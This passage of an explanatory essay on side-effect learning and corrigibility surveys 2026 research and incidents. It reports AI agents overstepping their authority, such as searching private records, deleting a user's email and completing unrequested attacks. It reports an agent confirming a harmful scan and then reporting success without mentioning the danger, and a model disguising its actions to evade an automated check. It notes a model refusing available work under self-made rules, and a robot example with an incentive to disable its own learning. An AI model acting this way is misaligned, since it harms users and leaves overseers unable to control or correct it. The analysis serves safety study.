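A nearest unblocked strategy shows that the system's information about values is incomplete, so more information would help in principle. A system that knew everything people care about could follow the instruction to avoid all bad plans without being patched, but this is close to ambitious value learning, which is a lot to require because of a few gaps. Improving how the system is updated requires much less. People need to see the new plan before it does serious harm, or be able to recover afterwards, and the system must still accept their changes. Norm avoidance also requires some information about what each exception is for.

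Updating is also the more practical answer when an objective leaves something out, as long as the system works slowly enough for people to notice the omission. The farmer has to check the well before the pump has taken too much water, but doesn't have to teach the robot a theory of how to be a good neighbour. As systems act faster, people have to check more often or limit how much a system can change between checks.

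A system needs more information about values at the start when its task has unavoidable large effects. A military commander, for example, can't correct a bad trade-off after the people it affected have died. Splitting a war into specific objectives reduces how much the system has to learn beforehand, because a person can judge the trade-offs in each objective before approving the next. But that person has to understand the effects of each objective and decide quickly enough for the smaller steps to remain practical.

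## Do language models already know which side effects people mind, and does it keep them from causing harm?

A robot that learns from scratch has to find out that people mind broken vases. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, starts with far more information. People have written about their belongings, money, privacy and grief, and a model that predicts this writing well learns in broad terms what they object to. Developers turn such models into agents by connecting them to tools like a mailbox or a web browser.

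A model may be able to label an effect as unwanted and still cause it while doing a task. Researchers have begun to test separately whether models can identify unwanted effects and whether they can avoid them.

### Training small agents to ask first

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, email and tasks. Each tool has a label for its effect. Reading the calendar changes nothing, while moving an event makes a change the user can correct later. Deleting an event or sending an email counts as destructive because it can't be undone. An agent must read something before changing it, must not repeat an action such as sending an email, and must get the user's confirmation before doing anything destructive. The agent's instructions state these rules, and a program replays its actions to check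 whether it followed them.

The main model in the study, Qwen3-4B, is small by current standards, with about 4 billion parameters. With no extra training, it took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 tasks. It asked before two thirds of the deletions but rarely before sending anything, although the rule in its instructions covered both.

The researchers first trained the model on transcripts of correct behaviour. They then used pairs, each consisting of a conversation up to some point, a good next action and a bad one. For example, the good action might be to propose cancelling a meeting and the bad one to cancel it. They compared three ways of learning from the bad action:

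- Unlikelihood training adds a penalty of −log(1 − p) for each piece of text in the bad action, where p is the probability the model gives it. The penalty is 2.30 when p is 0.9 and 0.11 when p is 0.1.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) compares the bad action's probability with its value before this stage, and pushes more weakly as the probability falls.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the good action relative to the bad one.

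A control model received the same amount of training on good actions and none on bad ones. The training changes the probabilities of actions directly, so these models, unlike the penalty learners described earlier, don't learn a separate score to plan with.

The tests included 775 harder office tasks, some of unfamiliar kinds, and 547 tasks in an online shop whose tools never appeared in training. The last column below counts payments, cancellations and refunds that the agent made in the shop without confirmation.

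| Model | Success, harder office tasks | Success, shop | Unconfirmed actions in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 51.7% | 74.4% | 7 |
| Control (good actions only) | 81.3% | 83.7% | 24 |
| Unlikelihood | 77.8% | 62.9% | 16 |
| NPO | 77.4% | 71.3% | 16 |
| DPO | 78.7% | 67.1% | 5 |

Training on bad actions made the agents less successful without correcting the mistakes it targeted. DPO produced the most careful agent, but that agent completed far fewer shop tasks than the control. The small counts in the last column also vary between training runs. A second NPO run produced 53 unconfirmed actions instead of 16.

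The models sometimes learned the wrong lesson from training. One kind of bad example in the office showed an agent handling several items one at a time. After unlikelihood training, success at putting several items in a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%. In another test, the agent was asked to reply to someone who had never written. The untrained model handled 75% of these tasks correctly, the control 17%, and the unlikelihood model 2%.

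The agents failed most clearly when a contact was ambiguous. In these tasks, a user asks for a meeting with someone by first name, two contacts share that name, and the agent must ask which one is meant before it changes anything. A lucky guess counts as a failure. The untrained model and every trained variant scored 0%. One of the trained models invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 meeting tasks. The agents had instructions to ask when information was missing, and some of the bad examples showed an agent acting on a guess. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that teaching agents to ask in this situation requires positive examples of that specific behavior.

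Training seems to have made the agents less likely to ask before buying in the shop. The untrained Qwen model usually asked, but the trained agents paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 purchase tasks. They had learned to ask for confirmation when using the office tools rather than before irreversible actions in general. Adding each tool's effect to its description and varying some of the tool names reduced unconfirmed actions in the shop only from 24 to 19, which could be chance.

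Three other small models showed the same pattern, with 1 or 2 unconfirmed actions before training and 6 to 45 after it. Before training, however, those models completed fewer than 15% of the shop tasks, and one of them hardly used its tools, so they had few opportunities to spend anyone's money. The Qwen result is more convincing because that model could already do most of the shopping. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, so we can't tell from this study whether larger ones would generalise better.

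### Recognising harm and causing it anyway

Larger models also often fail to act on what they know about risk. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports that models passed over 98% of tests that asked whether a destructive computer command was dangerous. Their performance dropped by more than 23% when they had to spot such a risk in a record of an agent's actions. When they acted as the agent themselves, they passed fewer than 26% of the tests. The gap persisted in more capable models and in models trained to reason at length.

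The drop on the second test suggests that models struggle partly because they don't always recognise a general danger in a particular case. The researchers' remedy fits this explanation. One component rewrites the agent's specific actions as a general description, and another checks that description for risks, which models do more accurately than checking the actions themselves.

Failure to recognise the danger can't explain everything, though. *SEAM* (2026) gives agents computer tasks in which the harm becomes apparent only when they combine facts from different screens. In one, the agent is about to confirm an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker. Each harmful task also has a harmless version. When researchers asked models directly whether to stop, and let them reason first, they answered "stop" on 90–97% of the harmful tasks and 9–15% of the harmless ones. Without reasoning, the figures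 were 62–73% and 38–44%, so the models were much worse at telling the two kinds of task apart.

During the task, agents often wrote that a scan could injure the patient, so they didn't need to be taught this, but they confirmed the booking anyway. Depending on the model, this happened in 50–87% of the runs that ended in harm, and the agents then reported success without mentioning the danger to the user.

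*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) looked for an explanation in models' internal activity. It studied cases where a model could take an action that broke the rules, judged that the action should be blocked, and still preferred it. Simple classifiers could detect safety information in the model's internal activity while it was choosing an action. Altering that activity in ways that changed the model's judgement had only a weak effect on its choice, while alterations derived from the choice itself had a stronger effect. This suggests that judging and choosing depend on partly separate processes, so improving a model's judgement may not make it behave more safely.

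*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a gap at an earlier step, between what researchers can read inside a model and what the model writes. A classifier trained on the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter model distinguished hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with a score of 98.2%, which is the chance that it ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one. The model's answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The classifier's score shows that the model's internal activity contained information about which cases were hazardous. However, the paper subtracts one number from the other, although they measure different things. A model with a perfect internal ranking could still miss half the hazards if it mentioned only the most obvious.

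The same gap between reasoning and action appears in tasks where nobody can get hurt. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model had to use a standard formula to choose repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs. Its written reasoning was correct 89% of the time, but it often failed to act on its own calculations. So a model that correctly warns against a harmful action and then takes it may be generally poor at acting on its conclusions, rather than giving people's interests little weight.

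### Overreach on harmless requests

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents do more than the user authorised when the request is harmless. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model and settings. Three of the models completed about 95% of their tasks, so general incompetence does not explain the overreach.

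The rate also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in about 14% of runs with two harnesses and 18.9% with a third. A single figure for how well a model respects limits can therefore be misleading.

On matched tasks in the same benchmark, agents overstepped at similar rates whether or not doing so directly harmed someone's safety or privacy. If knowing what people mind were holding the agents back, they should have overstepped less often when it would hurt someone. Perhaps they did not notice the harm, but in that case their general knowledge did little to help them avoid it.

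Such a test is hard to design. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) explains that if researchers list the permitted actions in the prompt, the agent only has to compare its plan with the list, so the test no longer measures whether the agent can work out the limits itself. But if the prompt doesn't state the limits, the researchers have to decide what the user would have allowed.

*OverAct* (2026) applies a strict standard. Across 720 episodes in eight areas involving private data, it counts the use of any tool that the user's literal words did not call for as overreach. If someone asks a banking agent for their balance and it also looks up their recent payments, that counts, though some customers would welcome it. The paper distinguishes this standard from what a given user would want, and doesn't claim that every excess is unwelcome. Its scores therefore count side effects, only some of which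 are negative.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a task in which an agent must draft a follow-up email and already has the contact details it needs. Some agents also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The most capable models went beyond their authority in 43–61% of cases, and the rate rose with capability. Overstepping was usually avoidable, since at least one agent had completed 86% of the analysed tasks without doing so. But the designers had removed tasks on which agents complied trivially, so the rates are a poor guide to how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

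More capable models do not always overreach more. *ScopeBench* (2026) uses 30 security exercises in which the agent can reach its goal only by crossing a stated boundary. Models crossed it in an estimated 13–66% of runs, and models with almost the same capability differed considerably in how often they did so, so training could make a difference.

### Newer models and developers' own tests

Comparisons between model generations give conflicting results. OpenAI's test checks whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. Anthropic's test, Siren, offers Claude models resources that would help with a routine task but lie outside the permitted environment, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated security tasks and counted how often models completed an attack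 nobody had asked for, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

| Test | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's scope test | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Anthropic's Siren | Mythos 5: 25.8%; Mythos 5.1: 12.7% | Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2: 0.6–1.6% |
| AISI's simulated attacks | GPT-5.5: 0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |

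GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on one test and the worst score on another. OpenAI based its own test on an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI had also taught Astra to stay within what users intended, as research vice president Amelia Glaese said in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra may have learned to respect limits in situations like the Hugging Face incident without learning to respect them everywhere. OpenAI later added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

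AISI's figures also need careful reading, because they count completed attacks, which depend on a model's ability as well as its willingness to attack. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol finished 21% of its attempts and Astra 97%, the completion rates would be about 6% and 29%, although Astra was no more willing to attack. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) similarly notes that a low rate of harmful actions can come from refusals or from runs that never reach a decision. OpenAI's usual safeguards were also off, and the model may have suspected that it was in a simulation.

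Even so, skill can't explain everything AISI saw. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and then took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a broader test, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a much smaller improvement than the fall from 48% to zero would suggest.

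The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse, and OpenAI shelved it in late September 2026, before its planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done, as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task but more likely to carry on without asking permission. Jain called the balance between the two difficult.

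Anthropic had the opposite problem, with a model that did too little. The Russian-language report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) gives figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2. On open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, the model stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions. It left feasible programming work unfinished in 6–13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. A company representative said that during long tasks Claude sometimes follows rules it made up so strictly that it refuses available actions.

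Mythos 5.2 is also among the models that scored very low on Siren. The tests are different, and there is no evidence that the two results share a cause. But an agent that does less will usually overstep less, as the cautious DPO agent did in the online shop, so a low rate of overreach is more meaningful when the agent also finishes its work.

Anthropic's overall risk ratings are less informative about side effects because they concern catastrophes, and an agent could delete a lot of email without affecting them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept that rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise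 tests more often than the company believes, and that their tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### Ignorance, weak motivation or a misread instruction

The damage an agent causes can look the same whether the agent did not know that anyone would mind, knew but gave this too little weight, or misread or lost an instruction.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During an internal test, OpenAI told it to share its results only on the company's internal chat. But the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on a public site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got past the restrictions on outside access to do so. Earlier models had given up when they reached those restrictions.

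Two sets of instructions conflicted, so the model may have misread which one applied. That would explain why it set out to publish the results, but not why it spent an hour getting past a barrier. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automated check blocked it, it disguised its actions and openly explained that it was doing so to avoid the check. It clearly had information about the restriction, but it may have had none about why people would object.

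OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training them to remember better kept their behaviour acceptable for longer, which suggests that some of the overreach came from forgetting. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless alone. When it replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

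An agent's own explanation of why it did something harmful is poor evidence of the cause. SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) retells the experience of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, who asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. The agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but it began deleting messages from her real one. The instruction had apparently been lost when the software condensed a long history to fit the model's working memory. When Yue asked about it later, the agent replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. But her question had mentioned the instruction, so the agent could have given this answer whether or not the instruction was available when it deleted the messages.

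Developers can also be unsure why a model misbehaves. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had prepared a way to copy someone's outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never used it. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the company suspected that the behaviour came from a safety measure, training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, but said it was uncertain.

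Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups its cases by what the model did, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or working around a limit on access to data. It reports that the cases had minimal real-world effects. Grouping cases by action helps people who have to block such actions, but a model might submit two identical forms for quite different reasons.

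Experiments can give clearer evidence by changing one thing at a time. In *SEAM*, the fact that made an action dangerous was sometimes in the record the agent was viewing and sometimes in an email it had read several screens earlier. Agents recognised that they should stop in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the fact was in view, but in only 2–14% when it was in the email. Having the fact in view also reduced harmful confirmations by 17–27 percentage points. So part of the harm came from facts that the agent had read but was no longer using.

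Stating the limits explicitly also tests whether a model misread its instructions. Exame reports that this reduced attempts to leave the permitted environment in Siren, so some of those attempts probably came from confusion about the rules. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra sometimes continued its attacks after being told that everything not listed was out of scope, so a clearer instruction would not have been enough in those runs.

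### Broad knowledge and narrow behaviour

Language models complicate the distinction between narrow and ambitious value learning. An agent built on one has learned about people's everyday wishes and their deepest values, but developers have trained and tested its behaviour in a much smaller range of situations.

Such an agent is still narrow by Shah's definition, which depends only on behaviour. By Christiano's, whether it is narrow depends on what counts as learning a preference. If being able to describe a preference is enough, language models were already past the narrow end before anyone trained them to use email. If the preference must guide behaviour, Kovalenko and Redchych's agents learned something narrower than any preference their users would recognise, since no user wants confirmation before an irreversible email but not before an irreversible payment.

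This weakens one argument for ambitious value learning. Unlike Arbital's imagined system for curing cancer, the agents in *SEAM* had information about which effects matter and often wrote it down. Giving them a deeper account of why people value their health would probably not have stopped them from confirming the scan.

But these tests mostly involve harms that nearly everyone would recognise. A model can learn from text written by millions of people that the bereaved treasure keepsakes, but not that the water in a particular bucket came from a husband's last bath, or which of two contacts with the same name the user means. An agent still has to ask about facts like these, and none of the agents in the office tests did.

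## How could side-effect learning be kept narrow and still be safe?

An agent can manage with narrow preferences if it asks about the facts it lacks and somebody is there to answer. Christiano's defence of the narrow approach relies partly on this. He gave three reasons to think the approach can achieve more than it first appears to, based on people's instrumental goals, how they deliberate, and what they can do with help from AI assistants.

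### Keeping people in control

Some instrumental goals are clear even when people's deeper values are not. Christiano's examples include staying in effective control of the AI systems one uses, acquiring resources, and better understanding what one wants. A system could learn goals like these and use all its ingenuity to pursue them. If it made money for its users, it would leave them in control of the money, because that is what they want.

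Learning to keep people in effective control gives the system one very general thing to avoid damaging. A robot that had learned this would not disable a house's main switch to prevent interruptions, even if nobody had ever mentioned the switch. Christiano grants that the robot needs a robust concept of control. But he thinks it can leave alone the cases where people's intuitions conflict, and can keep collecting data and asking its users as conditions change.

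In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argued that a rough model of people is enough for this. A system can easily predict that someone who presses the off button wants the robot to turn off, or that people don't want to be lied to. Recognising that a plan would mislead someone is also easier than inventing the plan, so a system clever enough to invent it should be able to predict that the person would object.

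He contrasted this with a system that accepts correction only because it expects correction to serve the long-term values it shares with its supervisor. If that system has the values slightly wrong, it wants a different future from its supervisor and has a reason to resist correction. A system that cares about its supervisor's short-term preferences can tolerate more error. Even with a rough idea of what the supervisor wants, it can work out that the supervisor would like that idea to be more accurate. Christiano therefore describes corrigibility as a broad basin, in which small errors tend to shrink.

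He also conceded that this reasoning mostly covers situations like those in training, and that learned corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against failures elsewhere. Predicting the supervisor's objection isn't enough by itself, since the language models in *SEAM* often identified an action as harmful and took it anyway.

Control is also more complicated than the off button suggests. Christiano later explained that by short-term preferences he meant what a person would want in the near term after thinking for a long time. One reader compared this to AlphaZero, a chess program. Its long-term preference is to win, its short-term preference is the move its network suggests before any search, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose after a long search. Similarly, a homeowner who gives a system all her passwords may feel in control at first but decide on reflection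 that she isn't. So the system has to do a little of the idealising that narrow learning was meant to avoid, though only about its next step.

Keeping people in control of a system protects their ability to correct it, but not necessarily the things they care about. If a robot kicks over a widow's bucket of bath water, she can still switch the robot off, but the water is gone. A farmer with perfect control of a pump can still drain a neighbour's well.

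A reader of *Corrigibility* raised a related objection that if people can always override their own systems, no system can bind its user to an agreement. One reply was that a system enforcing an agreement could answer to a kind of court instead of to either party, but this leaves open how to set up the court. The neighbour needs something like this court, because the farmer's control over the system doesn't help anyone else.

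### Deliberation and bootstrapping

Christiano's second reason is that even if a system cannot infer what people want for the distant future, it may have learned enough about their preferences to help them think about it. People make mistakes when they deliberate, and these mistakes usually get in the way of what they are trying to do at that moment, so a system can correct some of them without having learned anyone's ultimate values. Christiano suggests combining this help with more time, a large group of advisers and automated tools.

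For example, suppose the widow is deciding whether to let a robot use the water. The robot could remind her which bucket the water came from, and point out that she can refill the bucket but can't get this water back. It would correct a factual mistake and leave the decision to her.

In the comments, a reader suggested that deliberation may be safe because people can't do everything they would like to, not merely because they have good preferences about it. The reader imagined someone who wants to make themselves completely certain that God exists before thinking any further. They can't, so they keep thinking and eventually realise that this certainty would have been a bad idea. A powerful assistant might have granted the wish. Damage to people's ability to change their minds is therefore a side effect in its own right, and probably one that few users would think to mention.

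The third reason is bootstrapping. People with AI assistants may be able to form and carry out much more sophisticated plans than they could alone, so it may be enough to help them with short-term goals. On the farm, one assistant could track the water in every well for miles around while another worked the pump. The farmer would then notice the neighbour's shortage in time, although neither assistant had learned what a good life for the neighbour would be. But the farmer now relies on the first assistant to report the right things. If it measures only the quantity of water and not its quality, the farmer is no less likely to poison the well.

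Christiano wrote that it is unclear whether anything short of the most ambitious approach can solve the problem people ultimately care about. He reasoned that a sufficiently clever machine will make much better long-term plans than people can, and that people will want to use those plans, which go far beyond correcting mistakes that a user would recognise. He still expected good narrow value learning to make even superintelligent systems significantly easier to control, though he admitted that nobody understood the relationship very well.

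### Shah's success story

In Shah's picture of success, AI systems follow people's norms well enough to avoid catastrophe, and people use them as tools to make better decisions and develop better technology. The results may look superhuman by today's standards, but people remain in charge of where things are going. If they later want a system that settles space and arranges it by their values without supervision, they can first spend a long time working out what those values are. They could leave the problem of aligning systems that have their own goals until then, but would have to solve it before building one.

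In this story, learning about side effects only has to prevent mistakes that would take away people's chance to think and try again. A system making itself impossible to switch off would be such a mistake, while breaking a vase would not. Shah described a similar division of work when he agreed that much of his hope amounted to using narrow value learning to implement corrigibility. The system learns what its users want now, including that they want to be able to correct it, and people work out questions of ultimate value themselves.

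Under this plan, research could also help indirectly. Shah thought developers might build better systems because of what they had learned from a particular narrow algorithm, even if they never used it. He compared this to Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest paths, which he believed could have influenced the design of the internet without being used in it. That is plausible, but it gives no reason to expect any particular system to be safe.

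All of this depends on people correcting their systems over a long period. Shah compared this to a car driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Without sensors, the designers would have to predict the weather, the traffic and the friction of every stretch of road. With sensors, the car needs only a rough plan, because it can correct its errors on the way. People's feedback plays the role of the sensors. But Shah noted that the car's designers know where Los Angeles is, while people are still finding out what they want.

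### The incentive to stop learning

A simple way to build such a system is to keep an estimate of the reward, update it with each new piece of feedback, and always choose the action that scores highest under the current estimate. Shah pointed out that this gives the system an incentive to disable its own learning, because any later change to the estimate will lead to actions that score worse under the current one.

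Suppose a garden robot carries compost past a flowerbed every day. It estimates that cutting across the bed is worth 10 points a day and going round is worth 8. In fact, each crossing does 5 points' worth of damage, so a crossing is worth only 5. The owner will notice after a week and object, and from then on the robot will go round. These are the totals over 100 days:

| | By the robot's current estimate | True value to the owner |
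|---|---|---|
| Learning stays on | 814 | 779 |
| Robot disables learning at the start | 1,000 | 500 |

The robot estimates that it would gain 186 points by making sure it never hears the objection. A planner good enough to foresee the correction can reach this conclusion without any wish for independence.

A commenter on Shah's essay offered three replies. One was to design the robot's model of the world so that it treats feedback as a special kind of event that the robot's actions can't affect. The robot would then see no benefit in disabling its learning, but it would also see no harm in cutting the cable that carries the owner's messages if the cable were in its way. *Learning values versus indifference* describes the same drawback in agents designed to be indifferent to changes in their values. They accept correction, but they are also indifferent to whether the learning process survives.

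Another reply was to let the robot learn that people strongly disapprove of tampering, and to make that disapproval outweigh anything the robot could gain. Shah had not thought of this and found it promising. In the example, a penalty above 186 is enough for 100 days, but over ten years the gain rises to 7,286, so a fixed penalty has to be large enough for the longest plan the robot might make. The system also needs a good concept of tampering, because the robot could leave its learning system alone and cross the flowerbed when the owner is at work.

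The commenter added that a system gains nothing by altering people's brains if it expects them to go on disapproving of the plan afterward. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, describes such a design in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). The agent judges each plan by whether its supervisor would approve of it now. A plan to brainwash the supervisor scores badly because the supervisor disapproves of it now, even though they would approve after being brainwashed.

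The commenter's remaining reply proposed giving rewards more weight when the system is more certain of them, so that it benefits from continuing to learn. Shah agreed that uncertainty can help. Suppose the garden robot thinks crossing is equally likely to do 5 points of damage or none. If it can't find out, it does best by going round, which earns 8 points. If it can ask, it will cross when crossing is harmless, for 10 points, and go round otherwise, for an average of 9. Being able to ask is therefore worth 1 point a day, which gives the robot a reason to protect its source of answers.

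The robot has this reason to ask only while it is uncertain. Once it is convinced that the flowerbed doesn't matter, perhaps because it misread a wave from the owner as permission, it gains nothing from another answer. Christiano argues more generally that uncertainty about values doesn't by itself keep a system corrigible after it has taken in all the evidence, so the learning procedure still has to arrive at the right answer. *Learning values versus indifference* adds that an uncertain system has a motive both to preserve its learning and to manipulate what it learns. The garden robot would do best if the owner let it cross the flowerbed, so it might ask on a day when the bed is bare.

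Christiano thinks narrow value learning may work well enough for a system to learn corrigibility directly, as something its users want. The system then wouldn't have to depend on remaining uncertain. That seems the better foundation, because a person who has made up her mind about the flowerbed can still want her robot to listen if she changes her mind.

### Whether people can judge the effects

Asking people questions doesn't protect them if they can't tell what they are agreeing to. Shah was optimistic about this problem. He reasoned that if the remaining questions are too hard for people to understand, the system has probably already learned the simple parts, and those are probably enough to avoid catastrophe. He also expected people to have better tools to help them understand.

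The first argument is weaker for side effects than for values in general. A question can be hard because the facts are technical, even when the preference is simple. People don't need help deciding whether they want poison in their drinking water, but most couldn't tell from a list of chemical reactions that a plan would put it there. Better tools would help, provided they explain the plan honestly. Armstrong objected that this only works if the system presents the options and their consequences informatively, and that human feedback works best when the system is already well aligned with people.

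People also miss dangers they could recognise. Anthropic tested this with Claude Code, a programming agent that asks for permission before it runs commands, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It paid 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automatic classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands.

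The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so people guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic was also making a case for relying on the classifier. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant requests wear people out, but noted that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the harmful actions.

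Results were less bleak in a game about approving AI agents' commands. Players missed about one threat in three over 40,000 plays, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Some requests were impossible to judge without more context. For example, letting an agent read a certain settings file exposes a programmer's access keys if they are stored there, but is much less risky if they are kept elsewhere. The programmer would know where the keys are, but the players did not. By contrast, a patient offered a new drug knows whether she would mind a change of mood, but not whether the drug will cause one. A useful question about a side effect has to combine what the person knows about their own situation and preferences with what others know about the likely effects.

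### When questions outnumber answers

Even people with good judgment can judge only a limited number of effects. Suppose a system takes N actions a day, a share s of them have effects unlike any it has asked about, and people can give A careful answers a day (say, 50). If N·s is greater than A, then N·s − A questions go unanswered each day.

| System | Actions per day | Share with novel effects | Questions per day | Unanswered |
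|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 200 | 1% | 2 | 0 |
| Office assistant | 5,000 | 2% | 100 | 50 |
| Agents running a company | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 4,950 |

From the first row to the last, the number of actions grows 500-fold and the share of novel effects grows fivefold, so the number of questions grows 2,500-fold. The share would normally fall in a settled household, because the robot remembers the answers it has been given. It may rise when people give a system new kinds of work, or when the system changes its surroundings so much that the old answers no longer apply. Norms and the supply of people who can answer have to keep up with such changes.

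The company could employ 100 people to answer the questions, although they would have to know the business well and agree with one another. It could also tell each person to answer faster, but this may achieve very little. Hyrax, a website that reported on Anthropic's study, gives refusal rates for dangerous commands of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the first rate held for the first 50 requests and the second for all later ones, a tester would need 170 more requests to catch as many dangerous commands as in the first 50.

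A system can learn more from each answer by choosing the most useful questions. It can also ask about whole plans. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of plans, and infers that they read plans carefully and click through the requests. Users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the proposed design. Still, if one approval covers 100 actions, the 5,000 questions in the last row fall to 50, which people can answer.

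But the system then has to decide which actions the approval covers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, mostly because it misjudged what the user had consented to. It usually detected the danger, but it treated a request to tidy up some work as permission to overwrite the work's history.

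The system can't ask its supervisor about every plan either, because it has to score the plans it rejects as well as those it proposes. Byrnes notes that one person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, so a useful amount of AI labour might involve billions or trillions of judgements. He concludes that the system needs a learned substitute for its supervisor, and asks what happens when the two disagree. The substitute is also limited by what the supervisor knows, so it can't assess a step towards a new technology if the supervisor wouldn't understand the words used to describe it.

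### What the system has to generalise

Once people have given all the answers they can, the system must extend those answers by itself. If the company's agents settle the 4,950 unanswered questions this way and are right 99% of the time, they still make about 50 mistakes a day. The office assistant, with the same accuracy, makes one every two days. To match that, the company's agents would have to be right 99.99% of the time on the questions for which they have the least evidence.

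This fits awkwardly with Shah's definition of narrow value learning, under which the system isn't expected to generalise to novel circumstances. In *What is narrow value learning?*, he observed that even the few algorithms designed to work beyond their training conditions are meant to generalise relatively little. A system can stay within the definition by stopping whenever it has no answer, but with 4,950 stops a day it would be of little use to the company.

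The system also has to recognise when a preference it learned earlier no longer holds. A commenter on Christiano's essay imagined a system that had learned that its user values US dollars. If the dollar suddenly lost most of its value, the system might sell everything else the user owned to buy dollars. The commenter asked how the system would know that the preference had changed. Shah replied that by default it wouldn't, and that someone would have to work to keep the system doing what the user wants. He thought a system could probably learn to recognise when it needs more information.

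The commenter then asked what the system should do if the user was asleep. Shah expected that it could usually carry on as before, since people's priorities tend to change gradually, and that it would keep the user's options open when it was unsure. He also suggested training the people who give feedback to think carefully about consequences and keep options open, so that systems learn to do the same.

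The commenter worried that keeping options open is harder to learn than it looks. The idea is simple to someone who knows what the options are for, just as a large multiplication table is simple to someone who understands multiplication. But a system that knows only a list of everyday preferences may have to learn it as a mass of unrelated facts. For example, it would need to learn that selling a house closes off more options than selling shares of the same value, but may not for a family about to move abroad. Shah answered that he was speculating, and that the result would depend strongly on how the system learned. He added that someone unsure of their long-term goals should see the value of keeping options open, and he hoped that long-term instrumental goals, such as keeping some influence over the future, would lead to the same conclusion.
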